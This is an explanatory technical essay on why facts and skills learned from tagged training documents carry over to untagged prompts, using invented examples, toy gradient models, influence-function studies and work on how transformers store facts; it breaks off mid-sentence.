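# Why knowledge from tagged training documents carries over to prompts without the tag

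## What it means to learn under a tag and answer without it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to predict from an enormous collection of documents, which nearly always contains material its developer would rather the model did not use, such as insults, private data or instructions for making weapons. Developers can delete these documents before training. They can also put a tag (a token or short text that shows a document's kind or source) in front of each unwanted document, train on everything, and leave the tag out when people use the model.

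Transfer occurs when a model responds to a prompt without the tag using something it learned only from tagged documents. Gating is the opposite outcome, where the model can produce what it learned only if the tag is present. Documents are tagged in the hope of gating, but facts and skills often transfer. For example, a model can answer an ordinary question with a fact it saw only in tagged documents.

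### How training changes a model

Take a chemist who never existed, Ingrid Tvedal, and the sentence "Ingrid Tvedal was born in Bergen". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could follow. Early in training it might give Bergen a probability of 0.02 after "Ingrid Tvedal was born in". (All the numbers about Tvedal are invented.) The training program compares that guess with the token that really comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

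loss = −ln p(Bergen | Ingrid Tvedal was born in) = −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9

The vertical bar means "given". A probability of 0.03 would bring the loss down to about 3.5, and a probability of 1 would bring it to zero.

The probability comes out of a neural network, a stack of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the network's weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, and a large model has billions of them. For each weight the training program works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The list of all these rates is the gradient, and one training step moves every weight a little way against it:

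new weight = old weight − step size × gradient for that weight

After the step, Bergen is slightly more probable. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of making a model, repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples.

Training on the sentence about Tvedal updates the same weights that the network uses for every other prompt, tagged or untagged, and no step in the procedure stores the sentence separately.

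### Three treatments of the same documents

Suppose a website publishes gossipy biographies of a thousand invented chemists, including Tvedal, and the developer does not want the model to draw on the site.

The developer could delete the biographies, which is called filtering. The training program would then never compute a loss on "Bergen" at the end of a biography's sentence about Tvedal, so no biography would push the model towards that answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology text related to biological weapons.

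The developer could also train on the biographies as they stand, with the loss written above. Call the result the plain model.

Or the developer could put a tag, say the word RESTRICTED, at the top of each biography. Training one model to predict each document given its tag is conditional training, and the loss changes in one place:

loss = −ln p(Bergen | RESTRICTED … Ingrid Tvedal was born in)

The tag is now part of the context. Each training step makes "Bergen" more probable when the tag is present, and no biography contains the same sentence without it. The training data do not settle what the model should answer to an untagged question about Tvedal, so its answer depends on how the network generalises.

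In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of training text, and in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning marker into harmful passages.

Tags appeal to developers because they let a model train on documents that would otherwise be deleted. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the highest-quality tier of text got worse once training passed about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, apparently because they had exhausted the good text and begun to overfit it. Models trained on mixtures that kept the lower tiers, with quality tags attached, continued to improve. Developers usually filter out documents for worse faults than low quality, but they have the same reason to keep them, since a document written in an unwelcome manner can still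 contain useful information about chemistry.

### Facts, skills and propensities

Suppose the biographies also explain, with many worked examples, how to balance a chemical equation, and are written in a sneering tone throughout. Tvedal's birthplace is a fact. Balancing equations is a skill, because the model has to apply it to equations it hasn't seen. The sneering tone is a propensity, meaning a tendency to produce a certain kind of text, and a model can have it without knowing any particular piece of information.

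A tag may well affect these differently, and part of the reason lies in the other documents. Every polite document in the allowed data trains the model to write politely when the tag is absent, so the sneer has direct competition there. Nothing in the allowed data gives Tvedal a different birthplace. A model could drop the sneer in untagged prompts and still answer "Bergen", and a developer who had tested only for sneering would conclude that the tag had worked. (Balancing equations is harder to place, because the allowed documents probably contain some chemistry too.)

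O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction for filtering. They suspect that deleting documents can keep out precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of them, but does much less against propensities such as toxicity. This conjecture is meant to reconcile their own success with weaker results elsewhere. It covers only deletion, so whether the same distinction applies to tags would need to be tested separately.

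The tester also checks a fact or a skill by asking a question and marking the answer, but checks a propensity by letting the model write and counting how often it sneers, because the developer worries that it will sneer without being asked to.

### The transfer score

Transfer can be partial, so we need a scale to measure it. Suppose we train three models that differ only in how we treat the biographies, then ask each for the thousand birthplaces with no tag in the prompt. The accuracies here are again invented.

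| Model | Treatment of the biographies | Correct answers without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Deleted | 12% |
| Tag-trained model | Kept, with the tag | 60% |
| Plain model | Kept, without a tag | 80% |

The transfer score is the share of the gap between the filtered model and the plain model that the tag-trained model closes:

transfer score = (tag-trained − filtered) / (plain − filtered) = (60 − 12) / (80 − 12) = 48 / 68 ≈ 0.71

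A value of 0 means the tagged biographies helped the model answer untagged questions no more than if the developer had deleted them, and a value of 1 means the tag did not reduce how much they helped. Values outside that range can occur through noise or because tagging really did hurt or help, and they need explaining.

Marosi and Antal (2026) use a similar fraction for another purpose in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld documents that were about astronomy, about the programming language Rust, or in Chinese, later returned them, and tracked how much of the gap to an unfiltered model the filtered model had closed.

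A score below 1 could reflect gating, or the tag-trained model might have learned the birthplaces less well altogether, perhaps because the tag interfered with learning. Asking the same model again with the tag present distinguishes the two cases. If it then gets 80%, it did learn the birthplaces behind the missing 20 points, and the tag controls access to them. If it still gets 60%, the tag doesn't control access, and the model learned fewer of the birthplaces than the plain one.

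The score is also unreliable when the filtered and plain models score almost alike, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small error in any of the three accuracies can change the result a lot. The result can also depend on whether accuracy is expressed as a percentage or as log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The invented figures happen to give 0.71 on both scales, but the two can disagree badly near 0% or 100%.

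The filtered and unfiltered models must also be matched. Deletion shrinks the training data, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one pass of what remained, to match the unfiltered model's token count. This matters because the gap between the models can change as they improve. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, a model that had never received training signal on how to answer check (an attack on the king) fell further behind a fully trained model as it improved at everything else. As its general loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8, its odds of a legal escape, relative to the fully trained model's, dropped by a further factor of about four. A filtered model from an earlier stage of training, or of another size, would therefore give the wrong floor.

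### Other ways to know the answer

The filtered model got 12% of the birthplaces right without being trained on any biographies. A tag-trained model can get birthplaces right in the same ways, without drawing on the tagged documents.

An untagged document may state the fact. Developers sort documents with an automatic classifier, which misses some. For one medical filter, *DETER* (2026) reports that 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the training data at the setting that best balanced misses against false alarms, and cites earlier work in which a few missed documents were enough for a model to pick up the subject quickly. Tagging whole documents may also be too coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue from their results that models can learn from short stretches inside otherwise harmless documents. One sentence about Tvedal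 in a long history of Norwegian fertiliser would be enough. A missed document enters training without a tag, so the model learns the fact about Bergen directly in the untagged context, where the developer did not want it, and no transfer from tagged documents has taken place.

The model may also infer the fact from documents the developer allowed, such as an article that might mention that Tvedal's parents kept a bakery in Bergen for forty years. Chess gives the clearest evidence of how far inference can go. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models trained on everything. They were much weaker at telling legal moves from illegal ones. On pairs of boards where the same two moves swap legality, they preferred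 the legal move on both boards in 65–78% of pairs, against 93–97%. The rest of the data therefore supplied much of the skill, but not all of it. Inference should usually recover less about facts like Tvedal's birthplace, which are arbitrary, than about chess, whose rules apply in every game, but it will seldom recover nothing.

Finally, the question may give the answer away. "Ingrid Tvedal" sounds Norwegian, Norway has few large cities, and Bergen is a sensible guess. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that BERT, an early language model, made guesses like this. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. When they removed questions whose wording contained the answer and questions where BERT associated the person's name with the answer, BERT's score on a standard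 test of factual knowledge fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

Names carry a lot of information about nationality. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, found that a simple classifier using only letter patterns picked the correct nationality from 99 options 48% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. The language model GPT-4.1-mini reached 76%, though some of that may be recall of the people themselves. The options in a multiple-choice test can also give away the answer. Three language models all answered 405 of 1,273 biology questions correctly when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the answer options. On the remaining questions, their most heavily filtered model still scored about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

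An invented chemist makes a leaked document or a lucky inference unlikely, which is why experimenters like invented facts. The name still hints.

Subtracting the filtered model's score accounts for all of this. The filtered model has the same stray documents, allowed articles and questions as the tag-trained model and lacks only the tagged biographies, so the subtraction removes whatever both models could have got from other sources. Using pure chance as the floor would credit the biographies with every good guess about Norwegian names. The floor also greatly affects the transfer score. If the filtered model had scored 55% instead of 12%, with the same 60% and 80%, it would be 5/25, or 0.2.

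Researchers who study memorisation ran into the same problem earlier. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define how far a model has memorised a text x as a difference:

memorisation of x = average performance on x after training with x − average performance on x after training without x

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" estimated how much a model's performance on a document depends on having trained on it. It trained 400 models on each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of the documents. Boilerplate with many near-copies scored low, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. To measure transfer, the filtered model's training data must therefore exclude every tagged document about Tvedal and nothing else. If the experimenter also removes documents about Tvedal that the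 tagger missed, only the tagged model trains on them, and their effect is mistaken for transfer.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but other checks take less. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, test whether a continuation is much more likely under a single model after its own opening words than after openings drawn at random from the training data. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an older test had counted as memorised failed this one. Applied to Tvedal, the check would expose a model that answers "Bergen" for everybody, but it could not reveal that a model had learned her birthplace from a stray untagged page, because that model would also link Bergen to her in particular.

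A full set of three models still gives only one noisy measurement. *TRAP* (2026), a work on the memorisation of private data, explains that comparing one pair of models, trained with and without a sample, gives the right answer on average, but the result varies with chance differences in the data and training. Similarly, a transfer score of 0.71 from a single run of each treatment could change noticeably if the models were trained again.

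## Theory of how a training step on tagged text changes untagged predictions

Training on the tagged biographies penalises a wrong answer about Ingrid Tvedal only when the tag RESTRICTED is in the context. Two networks could both give "Bergen" a probability of 0.98 with the tag but differ without it. In the first, the tag has no effect, so the probability stays at 0.98. The second has a part that detects the tag, and it uses what it learned from the biographies only when that part is active. Otherwise, it predicts an answer from the sound of the name. Both networks have the same loss on every biography, and if no untagged document mentions Tvedal, they can have the same loss on all other documents too. Adding more biographies wouldn't create a difference in loss, because each new one would also carry the tag.

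Other networks with the same loss would give "Bergen" a probability of 0.3 or 0.7 without the tag, so the training objective does not by itself determine the untagged answer. The architecture and the optimisation determine which of these networks training produces. The architecture fixes how much of the network tagged and untagged text share, and the optimisation consists of the initial weights and the update rule.

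### A single step

Take one training step on a tagged biography, with step size η (also called the learning rate). Let f be some number that the network computes for the untagged question, such as the logarithm of the probability of "Bergen". The step moves every weight a little, and each move changes f a little. Adding up these changes gives, to a first approximation:

change in f ≈ −η × (gradient of f · gradient of the tagged loss)

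The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. This inner product is the gradient overlap. Suppose that raising one weight by a unit would raise f by 2 and lower the tagged loss by 3. That weight contributes 2 × (−3) = −6 to the overlap, and with η = 0.01 the training step's change to it raises f by 0.06. A weight that affects the tagged loss but not the model's answer to the untagged question contributes nothing, however much the step changes it.

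So a step on the biography makes "Bergen" more probable without the tag if the two contexts use the same weights in similar ways, and less probable if they use them in opposite ways. If the overlap is zero, the step has no effect on the untagged answer.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, uses a more detailed version of the formula, from Ren and Sutherland (2024), that splits the change into three factors. The first is the error on the training example, so training on a biography that the model already predicts well changes its predictions little, with or without the tag. The second is the overlap between the gradients of the network's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, for the two inputs. The third converts a change in scores into a change in log probabilities. In a long text, the input for each token is all the preceding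 text, so each token has its own overlap. For the token "Bergen", the tagged and untagged inputs may differ by a single word.

The approximation holds for one small step. Over a whole training run, the gradients change and the effects of the steps add up. A model with two weights is simple enough that we can calculate the total effect exactly.

### A model with two weights

Let the network's score for "Bergen" be

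score = w + αtv

where t is 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it isn't. The weight w works in both contexts and v works only under the tag. The number α is the strength of the tag's signal where it reaches these weights. A single word at the top of a long biography might leave only a faint trace by the time the model reaches "Bergen", which would make α small. The tagged documents call for a score of y, and the loss is half the squared error:

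loss = ½(y − w − αv)²

Any pair of weights with w + αv = y brings the loss to zero. With y = 6 and α = 1, the (w, v) pairs (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6) all fit the tagged documents perfectly, but their untagged scores are 6, 3 and 0.

Now start both weights at zero and run gradient descent. Call the error e = y − w − αv. Each step adds ηe to w and ηαe to v, so v is always α times w. Training stops when the error reaches zero, which means w + α²w = y, and so

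w = y / (1 + α²)  and  v = αy / (1 + α²)

Without the tag, the score is w, which is 80% of y at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1, and 10% at α = 3. A stronger tag signal leads to more gating, but in this model no finite α removes the transfer completely.

The gradient overlap gives the same result. The tagged score has gradient (1, α) and the untagged score has gradient (1, 0). The overlap between these gradients is 1, and the overlap of the tagged gradient with itself is 1 + α². Every step therefore moves the untagged score 1/(1 + α²) as far as it moves the tagged score.

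Transfer also depends on the starting values of w and v, because gradient descent ends at the zero-error solution closest to them. If w started at 0 and v at y/α, the error would already be zero and nothing would transfer.

The choice of optimiser can also change the amount of transfer, even with the same documents, tag and network. Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient. Here it would move w and v by equal amounts, and the untagged score would end at y/(1 + α). That is 67% of y at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 25% at α = 3.

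### From scores to answers

A language model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The scores are called logits. Suppose the question about Tvedal has ten possible answers, nine of them have a logit of 0, and training under the tag gave "Bergen" a logit of 6. With the tag, the probability of "Bergen" is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) = 403 / 412 ≈ 98%

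Without the tag and with α = 1, half of that logit remains, so the probability is e³ / (e³ + 9) ≈ 69%. For a model that had learned nothing about Tvedal, the probability would be 10%. The table uses the plain gradient descent results for the other tag strengths.

| Model | Logit of "Bergen" without the tag | Probability of "Bergen" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a tag | 6.0 | 98% |
| Tag with α = 0.5 | 4.8 | 93% |
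| Tag with α = 1 | 3.0 | 69% |
| Tag with α = 3 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Never trained on the biographies | 0.0 | 10% |

"Bergen" is the most probable answer in every row except the last, where all ten answers tie. A test that scores only the top answer would show complete transfer even at α = 3, where the tag accounts for nine-tenths of the logit. At α = 1, the same model's transfer score is 1 when measured by top answer, 0.67 by probability and 0.5 by logit.

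Half of the learned logit can look like full transfer or like none, depending on the logits of the other answers. If the allowed documents mention many Norwegians born in Oslo, "Oslo" might begin with a logit of 4. A logit of 6 for "Bergen" would still be higher, but a logit of 3 would not, and the untagged model would answer "Oslo" with a probability of about 66%.

Further training also increases transfer as measured by probability. The usual loss for language models, −ln p, never reaches zero, so more passes over the biographies keep raising the logit. If the tagged logit rises from 6 to 12, the tagged probability rises only from 98% to above 99.9%, but the untagged logit rises from 3 to 6 and the untagged probability from 69% to 98%.

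### When untagged documents disagree

So far no untagged document has said anything about Tvedal. Now add one whose target score is 0:

loss = ½(y − w − αv)² + ½(0 − w)²

Both terms are zero only if w = 0 and v = y/α, so there is now a single best solution, in which the learned fact affects the output only when the tag is present. The starting weights and the optimiser affect only how training reaches that solution. If the untagged document had some other target score u, the untagged output would end at u, regardless of the tagged documents.

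A tag thus gates what untagged data contradicts. Where the untagged data is silent, transfer remains.

Complete gating can take a long time if the tag's signal is weak. In the following examples, y = 6, the steps are small, and training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. At α = 0.5, the untagged score first climbs to about 2.4, because both contexts train the shared weight and the tag-only weight is slow to take over. The score takes about 20 units of time to fall below 0.3. At α = 3, it never exceeds 0.5 and falls below 0.3 in less than one unit. A model whose training stops early could therefore show transfer even though its data contain a contradiction.

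The polite documents in the allowed data contradict the sneer. Because the tag predicts the sneer, the model can fit both kinds of document by making the sneer depend on the tag. Nothing in the allowed data contradicts Tvedal's birthplace as directly. A page about a chemist from Trondheim trains the model to answer "Trondheim" for that chemist, but its gradients overlap only slightly with those for the question about Tvedal. Untagged examples in which the answer to a question about an obscure chemist's birthplace is "I don't know" would overlap more. By this account, the tag alone is not enough to confine a fact to tagged prompts, so a developer who wants to do that should also add untagged examples that contradict the fact or at least decline to state it.

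### Shared and separate weights before language models

*Regularized Multi-Task Learning* (Evgeniou and Pontil, 2004) split weights in this way long before anyone tagged training data for language models. It gave each of several related tasks weights that were the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and penalised the size of both. When a target is seen in only one task, the data fix only the sum of the two parts, and the penalties determine the split. If both parts are penalised equally, the shared part fits half of the target. If the separate part is penalised four times as heavily, the shared part fits 80%, as it does at α = 0.5 in the two-weight model.

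*Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009) applied a similar idea to programs that label words, for example by part of speech. Such programs often have plenty of training examples from one kind of text, such as newspapers, and few from the kind they are meant to label. Daumé gave every input feature a general copy, which is active for all text, and a separate copy for each kind of text. When there are only two kinds, two copies are enough, with both active for newspaper examples and only the general one active for the others. This is the two-weight model with α = 1, repeated for every feature. Daumé calculates that two examples of the same kind count as twice as similar as two of different kinds, which is the 50% case again.

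Daumé illustrates the method with the words "the" and "monitor". "The" is a determiner in both the *Wall Street Journal* and reviews of computer hardware, so the general copy can store that fact. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the newspaper and a noun in the reviews, so the separate copies have to store its uses. Training can separate these uses because "monitor" appears in both kinds of text. A word found only in the newspaper would get equal weight in its general and newspaper copies, and the program would apply the general copy's weight to hardware reviews.

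The method worked well for labelling parts of speech in medical abstracts, where Daumé had about 950,000 training examples from newspapers and 11,000 from the abstracts. Training on the abstracts alone gave an error rate of 4.15%. Pooling everything without marking its source raised the rate to 5.43%, while pooling with the extra copies lowered it to 3.61%. Marking the source evidently let the program learn what the newspapers had in common with medical text while limiting the effect of what conflicted. On sections of the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American English, the method often did worse than simple pooling. Daumé suspects that those sections were too similar to the other training text for separate copies to help.

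### Networks that learn their own features

In the two-weight model α is fixed, but in a deep network it can change, because training changes how the early layers encode their input. The network can learn to represent tagged and untagged text almost identically, which makes α small, or to keep their representations distinct. The outcome depends partly on which solution training finds faster.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) mathematically analyzes a simplified class of networks. Each layer only multiplies its input by weights, and gates switch whole sections on or off for a given input. The researchers specify the gates as part of the task, so the network doesn't have to learn them. The weights can still perform the task in many ways, and the theory predicts which way will dominate.

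In their main example, a network has several input banks and an equal number of output banks, and it must deliver the same four items from any input bank to any output bank. A route is one pairing of an input bank with an output bank, and training covers only some of the routes. The network can fit the training data perfectly either by giving each route its own path or by sending all routes through a shared middle layer. The shared layer also works on untrained routes, while separate paths do not.

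When the network had seven banks on each side and was trained on four outputs for each input, it made no errors on the other three. Its first hidden layer represented an item the same way whichever bank it came from.

The network learns the shared solution because a weight's update is the sum of contributions from every path that runs through it. A weight in the middle layer is on all the trained paths, so it grows faster than a weight that is on only one. In a network that contains both kinds of path, the shared path reduces the error first, and little error remains to train the separate paths.

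In a two-layer network, the strength of a path is the product of two weights, and the path grows in proportion to its current strength, so a path with a higher growth rate can end up much stronger than another. Suppose a shared path and a tag-only path both start at 0.001, the shared path grows twice as fast, and training stops when their strengths add up to 1. By then the shared path has grown about 970-fold and the tag-only path by the square root of that, about 31-fold, which leaves them at 0.97 and 0.03. In a single layer, the same twofold advantage would give a split of 0.67 to 0.33. The split in the two-layer network also depends on the starting strengths. If both paths began at 0.1, it would be 0.73 to 0.27.

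Saxe and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting weights. Networks that began with small weights learned a shared representation and handled untrained routes, while those that began with large weights failed on these routes despite also reaching zero training error. With large starting weights, the early layers barely change during training, so the gradient overlaps stay close to their initial values. Each input bank in this task has its own weights, so the same item looks unrelated when it arrives through different banks. Tagged and untagged sentences share nearly all their words, so their gradients should overlap somewhat even in a network with large starting weights.

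The shared solution also emerged reliably only when training covered enough of the routes, at least about 40% with ten banks on each side. Saxe and colleagues saw a similar threshold with real images, using rotated pictures as the different inputs and rearranged labels as the different outputs. They tested 10,000 combinations of rotation and label arrangement with handwritten digits and 1,600 with small colour photographs.

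A fact that appears only under a tag resembles an untrained route in the routing task. The network has learned to take in biographies with the tag and to answer questions about birthplaces without it, but it has never had to connect the two. The theory predicts transfer if enough other material appears in both contexts, which seems likely for a gossip site written in ordinary English about ordinary subjects. However, the 40% figure comes from the routing task and may not apply to language. That task also gives every route the same correct answer, so it never rewards the network for keeping the routes separate.

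Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the theory in both respects. They studied ReLU networks, a standard type in which a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so the network learns its own gates. In one test they compared a ReLU network with two hand-built gated networks that solved the same problem in different ways, and the ReLU network's learning closely tracked the faster of the two.

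The main task presents each item in one of three contexts and asks for its properties. Some properties are the same in every context, and others apply in only one. For the context-specific properties, the networks learned modules that were each active in two of the three contexts, rather than a separate module for each context. Each of these modules produced outputs for all three contexts, and other modules learned to cancel the incorrect outputs. Adding contexts or layers made the networks reuse modules more.

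By this account, gating in a deep network can consist of shared knowledge plus a learned correction, with no separate store for each context. Jarvis and colleagues trained on every item in every context, so the network always had an error from which to learn the correction. No untagged document produces such an error for Tvedal's birthplace, so the shared part of the knowledge should remain usable without the tag.

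### Influence in trained language models

Influence functions let researchers look for these overlaps in real language models. They estimate how a model's output would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given document:

influence on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document's loss)

This is the gradient overlap with an extra factor, the inverse of the Hessian H. The Hessian measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits a change to the weights. In the two-weight model, when an untagged document disagrees with the tagged ones, the overlap between the tagged and untagged scores is still 1, but putting H⁻¹ between the two gradients gives exactly 0, which matches the complete gating found above.

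When the untagged data doesn't constrain the weights, H has no inverse, because the weights can move along the line of perfect solutions without changing the loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that large networks often have this problem, and they handle it by adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction. In the two-weight model, this restores the untagged share of 1/(1 + α²).

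Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They took two English prompts, one about shutting down an AI assistant and one a simple factual completion about water, and found the ten English training passages that most influenced each. Then they translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same passages again. Their influence was negligible in the smallest model but grew steadily with model size, and in the largest model the English passages clearly affected the Korean and Turkish answers. Translation replaces nearly every word, a far larger change than adding a tag, so this suggests that large models have substantial gradient overlap between contexts that look very different. However, the test used only two prompts.

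The same study found a case with almost no gradient overlap. A training passage that mentions "the first President of the United States" and then George Washington influences the model's predictions on a prompt that mentions them in the same order. If the order is reversed, the influence drops almost to zero, even though the words and the fact are the same. Gradient overlap therefore depends on how the network processes the texts, which can differ greatly even when they state the same fact.

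Influence also varies by layer. In the largest model, passages that were influential through the lowest and highest layers tended to share words with the prompt, while those influential through the middle layers were related to it in theme. For a prompt about how economists measure inflation, the top passage in the middle layers discussed several economic indicators but never mentioned the correct answer, the Consumer Price Index. If the middle layers respond mostly to theme, a word such as RESTRICTED should make less difference there, but the researchers didn't test this.

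Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare facts with skills. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The most influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another, but tended to be the same for mathematical questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, even though the numbers differed.

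The influential documents also differed in content between factual and mathematical questions. For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, but the influential documents often showed a method. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, at least one of the 100 most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did.

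The difference suggests that facts and skills transfer for different reasons. Many documents teach a skill like balancing equations, and a developer will seldom tag all of them. Training on the tagged documents then strengthens mechanisms that the model has already learned from the untagged ones, so the skill should transfer easily, but the tagged documents may add little. A fact like Tvedal's birthplace may appear in only a handful of documents, all tagged. It transfers only if those few updates change weights that the model also uses to answer the untagged question.

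The contrast between few documents and many is not clear-cut. Ruis and colleagues found that influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones, at least in the larger model, which is the opposite of what one would expect. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also ranked only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that strongly influenced reasoning. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the intermediate steps and those documents didn't rank highly.

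Influence functions may be unreliable. Those that Grosse and colleagues computed describe small changes around a trained model, so they would miss larger reorganisations during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

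Retraining gives a stronger check. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. They removed every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and sentences that named only one part if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy on these facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Across the facts the model did lose, 66% of the ten most influential sentences per fact named just one part of the fact, and 19% named both.

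Much of a model's factual accuracy about well-known places and people seems to come from scattered evidence rather than from sentences that state the facts directly. A developer who tagged only the sentences stating that Paris is in France would leave most of that evidence untagged, and the filtered model would score nearly as well as the others.

Sindlinger and colleagues also compared three ways of computing influence and found that plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was the weakest. Ruis and colleagues had likewise found, by removing influential documents and retraining, that the full method picked out more important documents than gradient similarity did. Gradient similarity can mislead, as in the two-weight model, where the overlap stays at 1 even after an untagged document has made the gating complete. A developer who predicted transfer from gradient overlap alone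 would overestimate it for the material that the untagged documents contradict.

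## How a fact is stored inside the network and reached from a new prompt

To see where gradient overlap between tagged and untagged prompts might come from, we can follow a name through the network.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position:

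new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. So in "Ingrid Tvedal was born in", the vector at "Tvedal" cannot depend on "was born in". The model predicts the next token from the final vector at "in".

### Looking up the name and reading out the answer

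Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal vectors that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each prompt normally, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its normal value. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6.

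Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs work like a lookup table, in which the vector for a subject's name is the key and the value returned contains facts about that subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP so that a subject's key returned a new fact. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test.

The model looks up information about a subject before it reaches the words that specify which fact it needs. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J select the right fact. They translated the vector at the end of the subject's name into its 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of these were words associated with the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "quarterback",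 "NFL" and "retired". Switching off early MLPs cut the share of such words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

They then blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to earlier ones. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. So the last position first receives information about which attribute is needed, then receives that attribute from the name. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the attention output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token in at least one layer.

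In the Tvedal example, early attention layers would combine "Ingrid" with "Tvedal", and the MLPs would add chemist, Norwegian and Bergen to the vector at "Tvedal". Attention would then copy "born", and after that "Bergen", to the vector at "in".

Later work complicates this account. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing a fact also works in layers where the tracing method finds little effect, so the middle MLPs aren't the only place where a model can store one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models fit the earlier account, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the end of the name contributed more than the MLPs.

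Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found a second route to the answer. They fine-tuned four models (trained them further on a small dataset) on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at selected positions. Using the new weights at the first actor's name and at the last position recovered nearly all the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases one of the two positions was enough, so the final layers could supply a new fact at the last position even when the original weights had processed the name. This last-position route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

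### Where a tag can enter

A tag at the top of a biography can affect the vector at "Tvedal" only through attention, because the MLPs process each position separately. If attention carries little information from the tag to that position, the key is nearly the same with and without the tag, and the lookup returns Bergen in both cases. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised form of this recall, in which the weights automatically add the associated facts whenever the network's internal feature for Michael Jordan becomes active.

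A subject's key varies with the text before it. Meng and colleagues allowed for this when editing facts by averaging each subject's key over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens. The edits worked, which suggests that the keys for one name stay fairly similar, although short random openings are a weaker test than a tag that marks thousands of documents.

Suppose the lookup is linear, and the tag adds a vector to the key for "Tvedal", at right angles to it and α times as long. With only this one fact to store, the lookup behaves like the two-weight model.

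But a developer tags many documents with the same tag. Let the tag add the same vector to the keys of N chemists, whose own keys are equally long and at right angles to one another. After gradient descent from zero, the untagged key for Tvedal returns

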